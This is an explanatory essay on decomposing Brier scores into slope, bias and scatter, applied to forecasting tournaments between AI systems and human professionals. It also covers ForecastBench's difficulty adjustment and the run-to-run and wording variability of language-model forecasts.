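A forecaster can have a large slope without being able to tell which questions within a topic are more likely to resolve Yes. Suppose a set has 100 questions about whether a government will fall this month, of which 10 resolve Yes, and 100 about whether a sporting world record will still stand next month, of which 90 resolve Yes. The forecaster gives 10% for every government question and 90% for every record question.

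| Questions | Base rate | V | Slope | AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Records | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Within each topic the slope is zero because every question gets the same probability. In the combined set, 90 of the 100 Yes questions are about records and 10 are about governments, so their mean forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The mean forecast on the No questions is 0.18, so the slope is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

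The pooled covariance is the average covariance within topics plus the covariance between the topics' mean forecasts and their base rates. Here the between-topic covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and dividing it by the pooled V of 0.25 gives a slope of 0.64. If the forecaster learned to separate outcomes within each topic with a slope of 0.2, the pooled slope would rise only to 0.71, and most of it would still come from knowing that governments rarely fall and records usually stand.

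That knowledge is real, like the banker's knowledge of loan defaults, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which government will fall. A study of mixed questions should therefore report the slope within each topic as well as the pooled slope.

Wording can have the same effect as mixing topics. If the organisers had asked in half of the government questions whether the government would survive, rather than fall, those questions would have a base rate of about 90%. A forecaster who gave each government a 10% chance of falling would then have a slope of 0.64 on this topic alone, with no change in the Brier score.

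### Decomposing scores from mixed tournaments

In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) adapted the Murphy and Yates decompositions to these problems. They used data from a geopolitical tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which four forecasting systems updated their probabilities daily on 76 questions. The questions stayed open for 118 days on average and had two to five possible answers each.

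The tournament averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so questions that stayed open longer did not count for more. Merkle and Hartman kept these weights by replacing the ordinary means, variances and covariances in the decomposition with weighted ones. They also gave every question the same number of answers by adding dummy answers with a probability of zero, which do not affect the score.

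Merkle and Hartman still needed to decide which answer to each question should count as "the event". "Yes" means something different in each question, and a question about which candidate will win has no natural "Yes". They shuffled the answers to each question at random, calculated the components, and averaged the results over many shuffles.

On Yes/No questions, shuffling pushes every forecaster's base rate and mean forecast towards 50%, so it hides any real tendency to say Yes too often. The four systems' bias terms were between 0.004 and 0.006, and randomly shuffling 76 questions would leave about 0.004 (the Brier score divided by the number of questions) even without such a tendency. Shuffling also turns the slope into the average probability given to the right answer minus the average given to the wrong one, so someone who says 10% for every government again gets a slope of 0.64.

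If each question were coded by whether the status quo changes, the bias would remain meaningful, because it would show whether a forecaster expects too much change. Merkle and Hartman discuss this option, but many questions about quantities have no obvious status quo.

The table gives their results for the four systems on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. The forecast variance is calculated from their other figures.

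| System | Brier | Covariance | Forecast variance | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 0.472 | 0.492 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.334 | 0.508 | 0.577 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.351 | 0.442 | 0.462 | 0.205 |

System 1 has the lowest scatter, which Merkle and Hartman treat as best, but its low scatter comes partly from hedging. A calibrated forecaster's variance equals the covariance between its forecasts and the outcomes, and System 1's variance is below its covariance. System 3's forecasts have the strongest connection with the outcomes but are spread too widely, so it has the most to gain from moving them closer together.

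### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. It originally ranked forecasters by their raw Brier scores. That works if everyone answers the same questions, but new models come out every few months and answer new questions.

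The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, now adjusts for the difficulty of each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round has 250 "market questions" from prediction platforms and 250 "dataset questions" generated from data series such as share prices and counts of riots. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied an 80% probability and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04.

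Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a two-way fixed effects model to the scores, with one number for each forecaster and one for each question. A question counts as hard if forecasters did worse on it than they usually do. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the difficulty of the questions they answered.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs ForecastBench's calculation for market questions from the public code. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. The leaderboard converts this to the Brier Index, which is about 75.6 on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores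 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier).

This is a better correction than subtracting V, because a market price reflects how predictable each event was. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

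The published index still depends on the question pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from July 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. ForecastBench adds the pool's average difficulty to everyone's score, and that average had risen by 37%.

The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises every forecaster's squared error by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full amount therefore makes the average forecaster look too good on questions that the market got badly wrong. Dominus estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

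Critics have focused on the comparison with humans. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024 and that the statistical link to newer questions becomes less reliable every month. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depended entirely on other models. The institute has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

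Another complaint, from survey respondents quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that questions about weather, sport and financial data favour AI systems, which can process more data, over people with good judgment. Market and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. A different weighting could change the ranking even if all the forecasts stayed the same.

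Participants on the main leaderboard may see a market price before they answer a market question, so a good score on these questions can reflect the market's information more than the model's. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price.

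Difficulty adjustment corrects only the total score. It does not make slopes or scatter comparable across question sets, so a comparison of the Yates components should use questions that both forecasters answered.

### Sampling error

Even on shared questions, the components are only estimates. The slope is a difference between two means, so its standard error comes from the variance of the probabilities in each group and the size of the group:

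standard error of s = √(variance in Yes group / number of Yes questions + variance in No group / number of No questions)

With 33 Yes questions, 66 No questions and a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, the standard error of the slope is √(0.0625/33 + 0.0625/66) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. A measured slope of 20 points would be compatible with a true slope from about 10 to 30 points.

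When both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to σ/√(NV), where N is the number of questions. The base rate therefore affects precision too. If only 5 of the 99 questions resolved Yes, the standard error would be more than 11 points.

Comparing two forecasters is more precise when they answer the same questions. The difference between their slopes is the slope of the difference between their probabilities, so variation they share cancels out. In the example with 33 Yes questions, if their probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, compared with 7.5 points if they had answered separate sets of the same size.

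Bias is the mean of p − o, so its standard error is the standard deviation of these errors divided by √N. With a Brier score of 0.17, little bias and 99 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

These formulas assume independent questions. Bootstrapping by question is more flexible. The researcher draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then recalculates every component. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Dominus did this 2,000 times for the superforecasters' 57 market questions and got an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016 around the adjusted score of −0.0173.

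All forecasts on a question must stay together in the draw. Each system in Merkle and Hartman's data made 8,968 daily forecasts, but on only 76 questions, and forecasts on the same question change little from one day to the next. Questions that depend on the same event, such as one election, should also stay together. Merkle and Hartman's intervals come from reshuffling the answers to a fixed set of questions, so they do not show how the systems would compare on new questions.

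### How many questions a comparison needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated how many questions it takes to show that an AI agent is better than a prediction market. If the market price is b, the agent says p and the outcome is o, the agent's gain on that question is

(b − o)² − (p − o)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)o

Only the outcome o is uncertain. If the event has a true probability q, the variance of o is q(1 − q), and the variance of the gain is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². An agent who copies the market price has zero gain and zero variance, and the variance grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the price.

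The calculation assumes independent questions, true probabilities near 50% and an agent who typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions must be about 0.139 divided by the square of the advantage.

| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
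| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The lower rows describe agents who depart from the market by just as much but gain less. An agent who makes smaller departures needs fewer questions for the same advantage. An agent who always states the true probability gains (b − p)² on average, so departures of 10 points produce an advantage of 0.01. The same formula then gives about 620 questions instead of 1,392, because smaller departures also produce less noise.

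The paper's leaderboard is simulated, although it uses the names of real models as labels. The three best simulated agents led the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 predictions each, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

### Why bins matter

Murphy's reliability and resolution have another source of error, the bins, which Yates's components do not need.

Suppose a bin contains ten questions, each with a true probability of 30%. A calibrated forecaster says 30% for all of them, but the observed frequency typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points. On average, this chance error adds 0.021 to the bin's contribution to both reliability and resolution. The two errors largely cancel in the total score, but they make the forecaster look less calibrated and better at discrimination.

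Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured the effect in a simulation with 250 forecasts at six fixed probabilities. The true reliability was 0.034 and the true resolution was 0.029. The usual estimates of both were about 0.003 too high on average, and a standard correction removed most of this bias. The random variation was larger than the bias, with a standard deviation of about 0.012 for reliability.

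Narrower bins each contain fewer questions, but wider bins hide differences within them. When Merkle and Hartman rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05 instead of the nearest 0.1, both terms rose by about 0.02 for the system they tested.

An alternative is isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases from probabilities to frequencies. The data determine where the steps fall, so researchers don't have to choose the bins. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, compared it with fixed bins for recalibrating image classifiers. On one dataset, a binning method cut the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.009 (on a scale multiplied by 100) but raised the Brier score from 0.78 to 1.83, because it discarded much of the classifiers' ability to discriminate. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error to 0.027 and left the Brier score almost unchanged.

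In the electricity-price study, the choice of bins affected the conclusion. To test whether the market notices contained useful information, Lin and colleagues compared their system with a control that could recalibrate the same numerical forecasts without reading any text. Before looking at the 2026 results, they decided that if reliability improved by more than resolution, they would attribute the gain mainly to recalibration and would not credit the notices.

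The system's Brier score was 0.37% better than the control's. In units of 0.00001, reliability improved by 5.38 and resolution by 5.18 with the planned bins. Under the rule, the gain therefore counted as recalibration, by a margin of 0.20. But the bins left part of each score unexplained, 8.0 for the system and 3.9 for the control, both far more than this margin. When the researchers used 20 bins with equal numbers of forecasts, the rule no longer applied. They concluded that the data could not separate recalibration from resolution.

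Yates's components would have avoided the choice of bins, but they could not have made up for the lack of events. Of the 30,720 forecasts in the 2026 data, 480 counted as Yes, and all 480 came from five price spikes on three days. Lin and colleagues bootstrapped the data in three-day blocks, and only 2 of the 22 blocks contained any Yes outcomes. The interval for the 0.37% improvement ran from −9.74% to +1.39%.

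## Slope and bias in tournaments between AI systems and professionals

Few researchers publish a forecaster's slope. The forecasting platform Metaculus did so for two tournaments in 2024, calling it "discrimination" but calculating it in the same way. AI systems and professional forecasters answered the same questions in these tournaments, so V was the same for both.

The AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, typically search for news about a question and have one or more language models turn the results into a probability. Metaculus picks its professionals, or Pros, for their forecasting records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

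### The third quarter of 2024

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported on the first tournament, in which 55 bots competed for $30,000. All the questions were Yes/No, and ten Pros answered 113 of them. Metaculus used the remaining questions to select a bot team. It ranked the bots, calculated the median forecast for teams of two to ten, and kept the nine-bot team, which scored best. It then compared that team's median with the Pros' median on the 113 shared questions.

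The Pros had a slope of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for the bots. The Pros were also more accurate overall. Their median beat the bot team and each of the 34 individual bots that had answered more than half of the Pros' questions.

Metaculus measured accuracy with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. When a question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability). When it resolves No, the formula uses their probabilities of No. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team averaged −11.3, with a 95% interval from −21.8 to −0.7.

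Differences in this score don't convert to differences in Brier score at a fixed rate. Liptay gives two examples of a forecaster who would score about −11.3 against someone who knew the true probabilities. In one, every event has a true probability of 50% and the forecaster says 28% or 72% at random, which adds 0.048 to the Brier score. In the other, the true probability is 10% and the forecaster says 1.4% or 30% at random, which adds only 0.024.

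The bots' probabilities were also too high. Events they forecast at 29% happened 12% of the time. Liptay plotted calibration by sorting forecasts into five equal groups, so if this figure describes one group, it comes from about 23 questions, of which about three resolved Yes. With calibrated 29% forecasts, three or fewer would resolve Yes about 7% of the time. But the bots' calibration curve as a whole lay noticeably below the line of perfect calibration, and on the five questions where they lost most to the Pros, they gave probabilities of 70% to 75% and the answer was No.

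Liptay suggested a simple correction that would lower a forecast of 30% to 20%. If the bots' forecasts were 10 points too high on every question, this bias would have added 0.01 to their Brier score. Their lower slope probably added more. Liptay doesn't give the base rate, but if it was between 25% and 50%, the Brier scores of two calibrated forecasters with slopes of 0.36 and 0.21 would differ by 0.028 to 0.038.

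Liptay took the lower slope to mean that the bots knew less than the Pros. That is likely, but some of the difference may have been hedging. The bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% and stayed closer to 50%, and Metaculus later described the team as underconfident. (The bots also gave inconsistent answers to logically related questions.)

### The fourth quarter of 2024

The next tournament is a cleaner test of slope because both sides appeared well calibrated. It had 44 bots and 402 questions, of which the Pros answered 122. The main comparison covered 96 weighted questions, with weights that reduced the influence of groups of related questions.

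This time the selection procedure produced a team with only one bot, pgodzinai. Phil Godzin, a software engineer, built it in between 15 and 40 hours. For each question, the bot ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. In the prompt, Godzin told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. The second statement directly addresses upward bias.

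The Pros' slope was 44 points and the bot's was 26. The Pros' forecasts were also further from 50%. Their lowest fifth averaged 2%, compared with 7% for the bot, and their highest fifth averaged 87%, compared with 76%. Metaculus attributed the Pros' greater accuracy to better discrimination, not better calibration.

About twice as many questions resolved No as Yes, so the base rate was close to one third and V was close to 0.222. That is enough to calculate V(1 − s)². For the other two terms, the table gives the values they would have if both forecasters were exactly calibrated, which are zero for bias and s(1 − s)V for scatter.

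| Forecaster | Slope | V(1 − s)² | Scatter if calibrated | Brier if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pros' median | 0.44 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.124 |
| pgodzinai | 0.26 | 0.122 | 0.043 | 0.164 |

(The terms don't quite add up because of rounding.)

The slope term favours the Pros by 0.052. Their larger slope also requires slightly more scatter, which reduces the advantage to 0.040.

The bot's forecasts fit the assumption well. Its slope was 26 points, and a calibrated forecaster with that slope would average about 51% on Yes questions and 25% on No questions. The bot averaged 50% on Yes questions, which implies an average of 24% on No questions.

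The Pros are harder to check because Metaculus said only that their forecasts on questions that resolved Yes were slightly over 50%. If the Pros were calibrated, those forecasts should have averaged about 63%. Metaculus had used nearly the same words in the previous quarter, so the description may be loose. If the average was really 55%, the Pros' forecasts were about 8 points too low overall, which would add 0.006 to their Brier score.

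The head-to-head score is another reason to think 0.040 may overestimate the gap. The bot scored −8.9, with an interval from −18.8 to 1. By Metaculus's reference points, a score of −8.9 corresponds to a Brier difference of 0.040 when the true probability is 50%, but only 0.018 when it is 10%. The interval is wide enough to be consistent with either difference.

The difference in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but the 18-point difference in slope is harder to attribute to chance. It is more than twice the 7.5-point standard error in the earlier example, which used separate sets of 99 questions, whereas here both sides answered the same questions.

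### Limits of the 2024 slopes

Metaculus did not publish the scatter, so the scores of 0.124 and 0.164 depend on both sides being calibrated. The evidence for that is fairly weak because each point on the calibration curve represents roughly 20 questions. Even if events given 76% have a 76% chance, the observed frequency in a group of 20 will often be anywhere from 60% to 90%, so moderate overconfidence or hedging could easily go unnoticed.

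The slopes were also unweighted, unlike the head-to-head scores. Many questions in the tournament were parts of a larger question, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two executive orders, more than three, or more than four. Each part counted fully towards the slope. A forecaster can get a higher slope on such a series just by knowing that low thresholds are easier to pass than high ones.

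Another problem is that the comparison is between the median of ten people and a single bot. The median cancels some individual errors, so a typical Pro working alone would probably have scored worse. It is less clear that using only one bot hurt the bots' score much. On the questions used for selection, pgodzinai alone scored 29.0 on Metaculus's baseline scale, where higher is better, and the median of the ten best bots scored 26.3. Each of pgodzinai's forecasts was also already an average of several model runs.

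Individual questions are a poor guide to why the Pros won, because almost any forecaster will look miscalibrated if you pick out their worst questions. On the five questions where the bot pgodzinai lost most, it gave probabilities of 12% to 23% and every answer was Yes. Metaculus pointed out that if those probabilities had been right, five Yes answers would happen less than once in a thousand times. But the Pros look almost as bad on the five questions where the bot gained most. They gave probabilities of 62% to 91% and every answer was No, which by the same calculation had a chance of about one in 2,000.

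One of those questions was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave a probability of 72%. The bot used a figure of $1.2 trillion and gave 3%. The answer was No, so the bot's factual error greatly improved its score. Over many questions, errors like this should reduce a forecaster's slope. Metaculus thought the Pros were generally better at finding information.

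The change between the two quarters is also hard to interpret. The slope gap grew from 15 to 18 points while the head-to-head gap shrank from 11.3 to 8.9, as one would expect if the bots had fixed their bias without catching up on slope. But neither change is large compared with the sampling error, and Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions in the fourth quarter.

### The gap widens, then nearly closes

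Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025. The Yates decomposition applies only to the Yes/No questions, so the table gives their scores separately.

| Round | All questions | 95% interval | Yes/No questions only | Number of Yes/No questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 | 113 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 | 96 (weighted) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 | 48 |
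| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 | 55 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.51 | 63 |

The new question types explain much of the bots' apparent decline in early 2025. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter for Metaculus, found that the bots scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions but −9.8 on Yes/No questions, close to their result in late 2024. In the second quarter the bots did worse on Yes/No questions as well, but with 55 questions the change could easily be due to chance.

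The Pros may also have been improving. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more than AI tools had. A simple bot that Metaculus ran on GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. This suggests that the other bots were getting better, although the GPT-4o bot's prompt and news source also changed over that period.

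The gap then almost disappeared. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a spring result of −1.25 on 99 questions, again using the median forecast of a team of ten bots. This round had fewer multiple-choice questions, but that explains little of the improvement. If the bots had kept their scores from the second quarter of 2025 on each question type, they would have scored about −18.7 on the new mix.

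*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest gap as −0.26. The p-value of 0.935 implies a confidence interval of roughly −7 to 6, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784).

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots, but this lead is shrinking too. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. These rankings use total scores across all questions, so they penalise bots that miss some. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and ranked below all ten Pros, but its average score would have put it fifth.

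### Which component closed the gap

Neither Wilson's spring report nor the main findings of the summer report include slopes, mean forecasts by outcome or calibration curves. The component that closed the gap is therefore unknown.

A higher slope is the most likely explanation, because the bots of 2026 used much stronger models and most of the 2024 gap seems to have come from slope. But equal scores don't require equal slopes. If the slopes were still 44 points for the Pros and 26 for the bots, the Pros would need about 0.052 more scatter and squared bias combined for the scores to be equal. That would mean the Pros had become clearly miscalibrated, which is possible but would be surprising.

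The widths of the intervals imply that the head-to-head score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and about 18 in spring 2026. The bots and the Pros were giving much more similar probabilities by spring 2026, which also makes a large slope gap less likely.

Bias may also have played a part. Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 with Platt scaling improved their Brier score on Yes/No questions by 0.016 on average. Platt scaling corrects bias and overconfidence together, so this figure doesn't separate them. One bot maker in that period thought upward bias was so serious that their bot stopped submitting Yes/No forecasts above 50%. They later regretted this because competitors earned points on the questions the bot skipped.

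A bias can also shrink without any change in the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the tournament's Yes/No questions resolved Yes, while in spring 2026 Metaculus counted 33%. Bots whose forecasts averaged 33% in both rounds would have been 13 points too high in the first, which would have added 0.017 to their Brier score, and unbiased in the second. But those base rates are for the whole tournament, and they may have been different for the questions that the Pros also answered.

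In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because the bots tended to win by larger margins. This can happen when one side gives more extreme probabilities. Suppose the Pros forecast 90% and the bots forecast 80% for events that happen 85% of the time. The Pros win 85% of the questions by 12 points each and the bots win the rest by 69 points each, so their average scores are almost equal. Luck on a few questions could produce the same pattern.

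Metaculus published the forecasts of both the AI systems and the professionals for the second quarter of 2025, and it often shares its data with researchers. Calculating the slope, bias and scatter of the forecasts on Yes/No questions in that round and in spring 2026 would show which of the three changed.

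## Scatter and its sources

Scatter, which Metaculus did not publish for its 2024 tournaments, can have four sources:

- The questions really differed, so even a calibrated forecaster would have given them different probabilities.
- The answers vary at random. A language model may say 55% on one run and 70% on the next.
- The answers depend on irrelevant wording, such as whether a question asks if a government will fall or if it will survive.
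- The forecaster makes the same mistake about a particular question on every run, perhaps because it misunderstands an election rule.

Real differences account for the benchmark amount of scatter, s(1 − s)V. If the three kinds of error are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, each adds its variance to that amount. Errors can still be present when scatter equals the benchmark, because hedging can offset the scatter they add.

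### What averaging removes

Suppose a model answers the same question many times, and its answers vary around their long-run average with variance τ². The mean of k independent answers has the same long-run average, but its variance around it is only τ²/k. Random errors average zero on both Yes and No questions, so averaging leaves the expected slope and bias unchanged. The whole gain comes from scatter:

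Brier score of the average = Brier score of one answer − τ²(1 − 1/k)

A second answer gives half of the possible gain, and ten answers give 90% of it.

In an invented example, half the questions resolve Yes, and a calibrated forecaster with the available information would say 30% and 70% equally often. The slope, s, is 0.16, so V(1 − s)² is 0.1764. A model has the same information, but its answers contain a recurring error of 10 points, a wording error of 5 points and a random error of 10 points, each equally likely to raise or lower the answer.

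| Source of scatter | One answer | Ten answers, same wording | Ten wordings, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 0.0336 | 0.0336 | 0.0336 |
| Recurring errors | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Wording | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| Random variation | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Total scatter | 0.0561 | 0.0471 | 0.0449 |
| Brier score | 0.2325 | 0.2235 | 0.2213 |

Varying the wording costs no more than repeating it and removes more of the error. Neither method reduces the recurring errors. (If a wording raised every answer by the same amount, the effect would be bias, not scatter.)

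### How much answers vary between runs

The formula can also be used to estimate τ². If averaging k answers lowers the Brier score by d, τ² is about d × k/(k − 1).

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with a web search tool ten times on each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers from GPT-OSS-120B, before and after training. The last column of the table applies the formula to their scores, but the result is only approximate for the medians because the formula assumes means.

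| Forecaster | Combination | Brier, single answers | Brier, combined | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with search | Mean of 10 | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 10.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | Median of 5 | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 9.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on the Brier score | Median of 5 | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 6.9 points |

For GPT-5.1, the Brier score fell by 6.6%, and even an unlimited number of runs would lower it by only about 7.3%. Most of the score therefore did not come from random variation between runs.

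Combining answers also raised the untrained GPT-OSS-120B's AUC from 0.725 to 0.742. AUC can rise even when the slope stays the same, because with less random variation, fewer pairs of events are ranked in the wrong order.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured an average difference of 8 to 10 points between two answers to the same prompt in the models that the researchers ran on their own computers. If the answers were normally distributed, that would imply a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points.

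Other forecasts are much steadier. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four models whether cancer trials would run to completion, and repeated 150 of the questions six times. The median standard deviation was about 2 points for every model. One likely reason is that the prompts contained a fixed description of each trial, whereas GPT-5.1 could find different evidence with every search. The models also recognised many of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact registry number from the design alone for 69% of the full set.

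The median doesn't show a serious problem with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 43% of the repeated trials its answer never changed, but on 21% it jumped between 0% and 100%. Scatter is an average of squared distances, so a few answers far from the mean can affect it more than many steady ones. The jumps alone contribute at least 0.017 to the average variance, more than the total random variance implied for GPT-5.1.

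Averaging over the numbers a model might have written can remove some random variation without asking the model again. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that does this, weighting each number by the probability the model assigned to it. The system's forecasts stayed within 1% of each other across runs. The method averages only over the final number, so it would not remove variation in any reasoning that came before it.

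### Wording and recurring errors

Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 about the opposite of each event. The evidence and the outcomes were the same, so a forecaster unaffected by wording would get the same Brier score on both versions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones.

The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%. GPT-5.1's totals were typically off by 22 points (the root mean square). Averaging ten runs of each question cut the mean squared error by 76%. The averaging formula then implies that about 85% of the original squared error was random, and that unlimited runs would leave a typical discrepancy of about 8 points. Most of what looked like sensitivity to wording was therefore run-to-run variation.

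Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models for errors that persist when the wording changes. In one item, several sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and one of them was a newspaper that might be careful or careless. Potash asked in separate prompts for the probability of closure, the probability that the newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy

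0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

where 0.258 is the chance that the newspaper is careful and 0.307 is the overall chance of closure. If a model's direct answer differs from the result of its own calculation, at least one of its probabilities is wrong.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. The part that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The intervals overlap, but the estimates suggest that averaging across wordings would help GLM more than Gemini.

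In most of the models, the persistent gaps were too high on some items and too low on others, so no fixed shift could correct them. Larger gaps also correlated with larger errors against the true probabilities (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). A researcher could therefore use the gaps to flag unreliable answers before any outcome is known.

Potash used each wording only once, so his measure of "rewording noise" also includes variation that would have occurred with identical prompts. Separating the two would require several runs of each wording.

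### Logical inconsistency

In the 2024 Metaculus tournament, Liptay compared forecasts on sets of related questions. In one set, the questions were whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The probabilities for the last two questions should add up to the probability for the first. Across the sets, they added up to 1.24 times the first for the bot team and 1.02 times for the professionals.

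If the bots gave 50% to the whole, a ratio of 1.24 would mean they gave 62% to the two parts together. The three probabilities would then be wrong by at least 4 points on average, whatever the true values were. Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause, because each forecast was the median of nine bots. Some of the excess may come from bias, since the bots' probabilities were generally too high.

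The professionals' 1.02 may come from the way Metaculus combined their answers. Each professional's forecasts were consistent with each other, but the medians of consistent forecasts don't have to be.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by how much a bettor could be certain to gain from it. The same idea works with the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Whatever happens, the squared errors add up to 0.52. Giving 50% to both would reduce the total to 0.50, a guaranteed improvement of 0.02. *Consistency Checks* found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length, according to a review in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), and also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

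More recent systems still fail these checks. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one had to happen. Its probabilities for each set should have totalled 100%, but the totals were typically off by 47 points. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by only 21%, compared with 76% for an event and its opposite, so most of the inconsistency in these larger sets recurred on every run.

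Using a different model for each outcome can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In examples from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), the probabilities of each party winning the 2026 New York governor's race added up to about 134%, and those for the number of international health emergencies declared in 2026 added up to 71%.

Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite passes the simplest consistency check, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. Making forecasts consistent also doesn't always improve them on the original questions. Averaging GPT-5.1's probability for each event with the one implied by its answer about the opposite would give a Brier score of about 0.152, no better than using the original answer alone. The averaging is only guaranteed to improve the combined score on both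 versions of the question, and here all of the improvement would be on the negated version.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reducing inconsistency. The table shows changes relative to single GPT-5.1 answers. The last column covers totals that should equal 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in squared error of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
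| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
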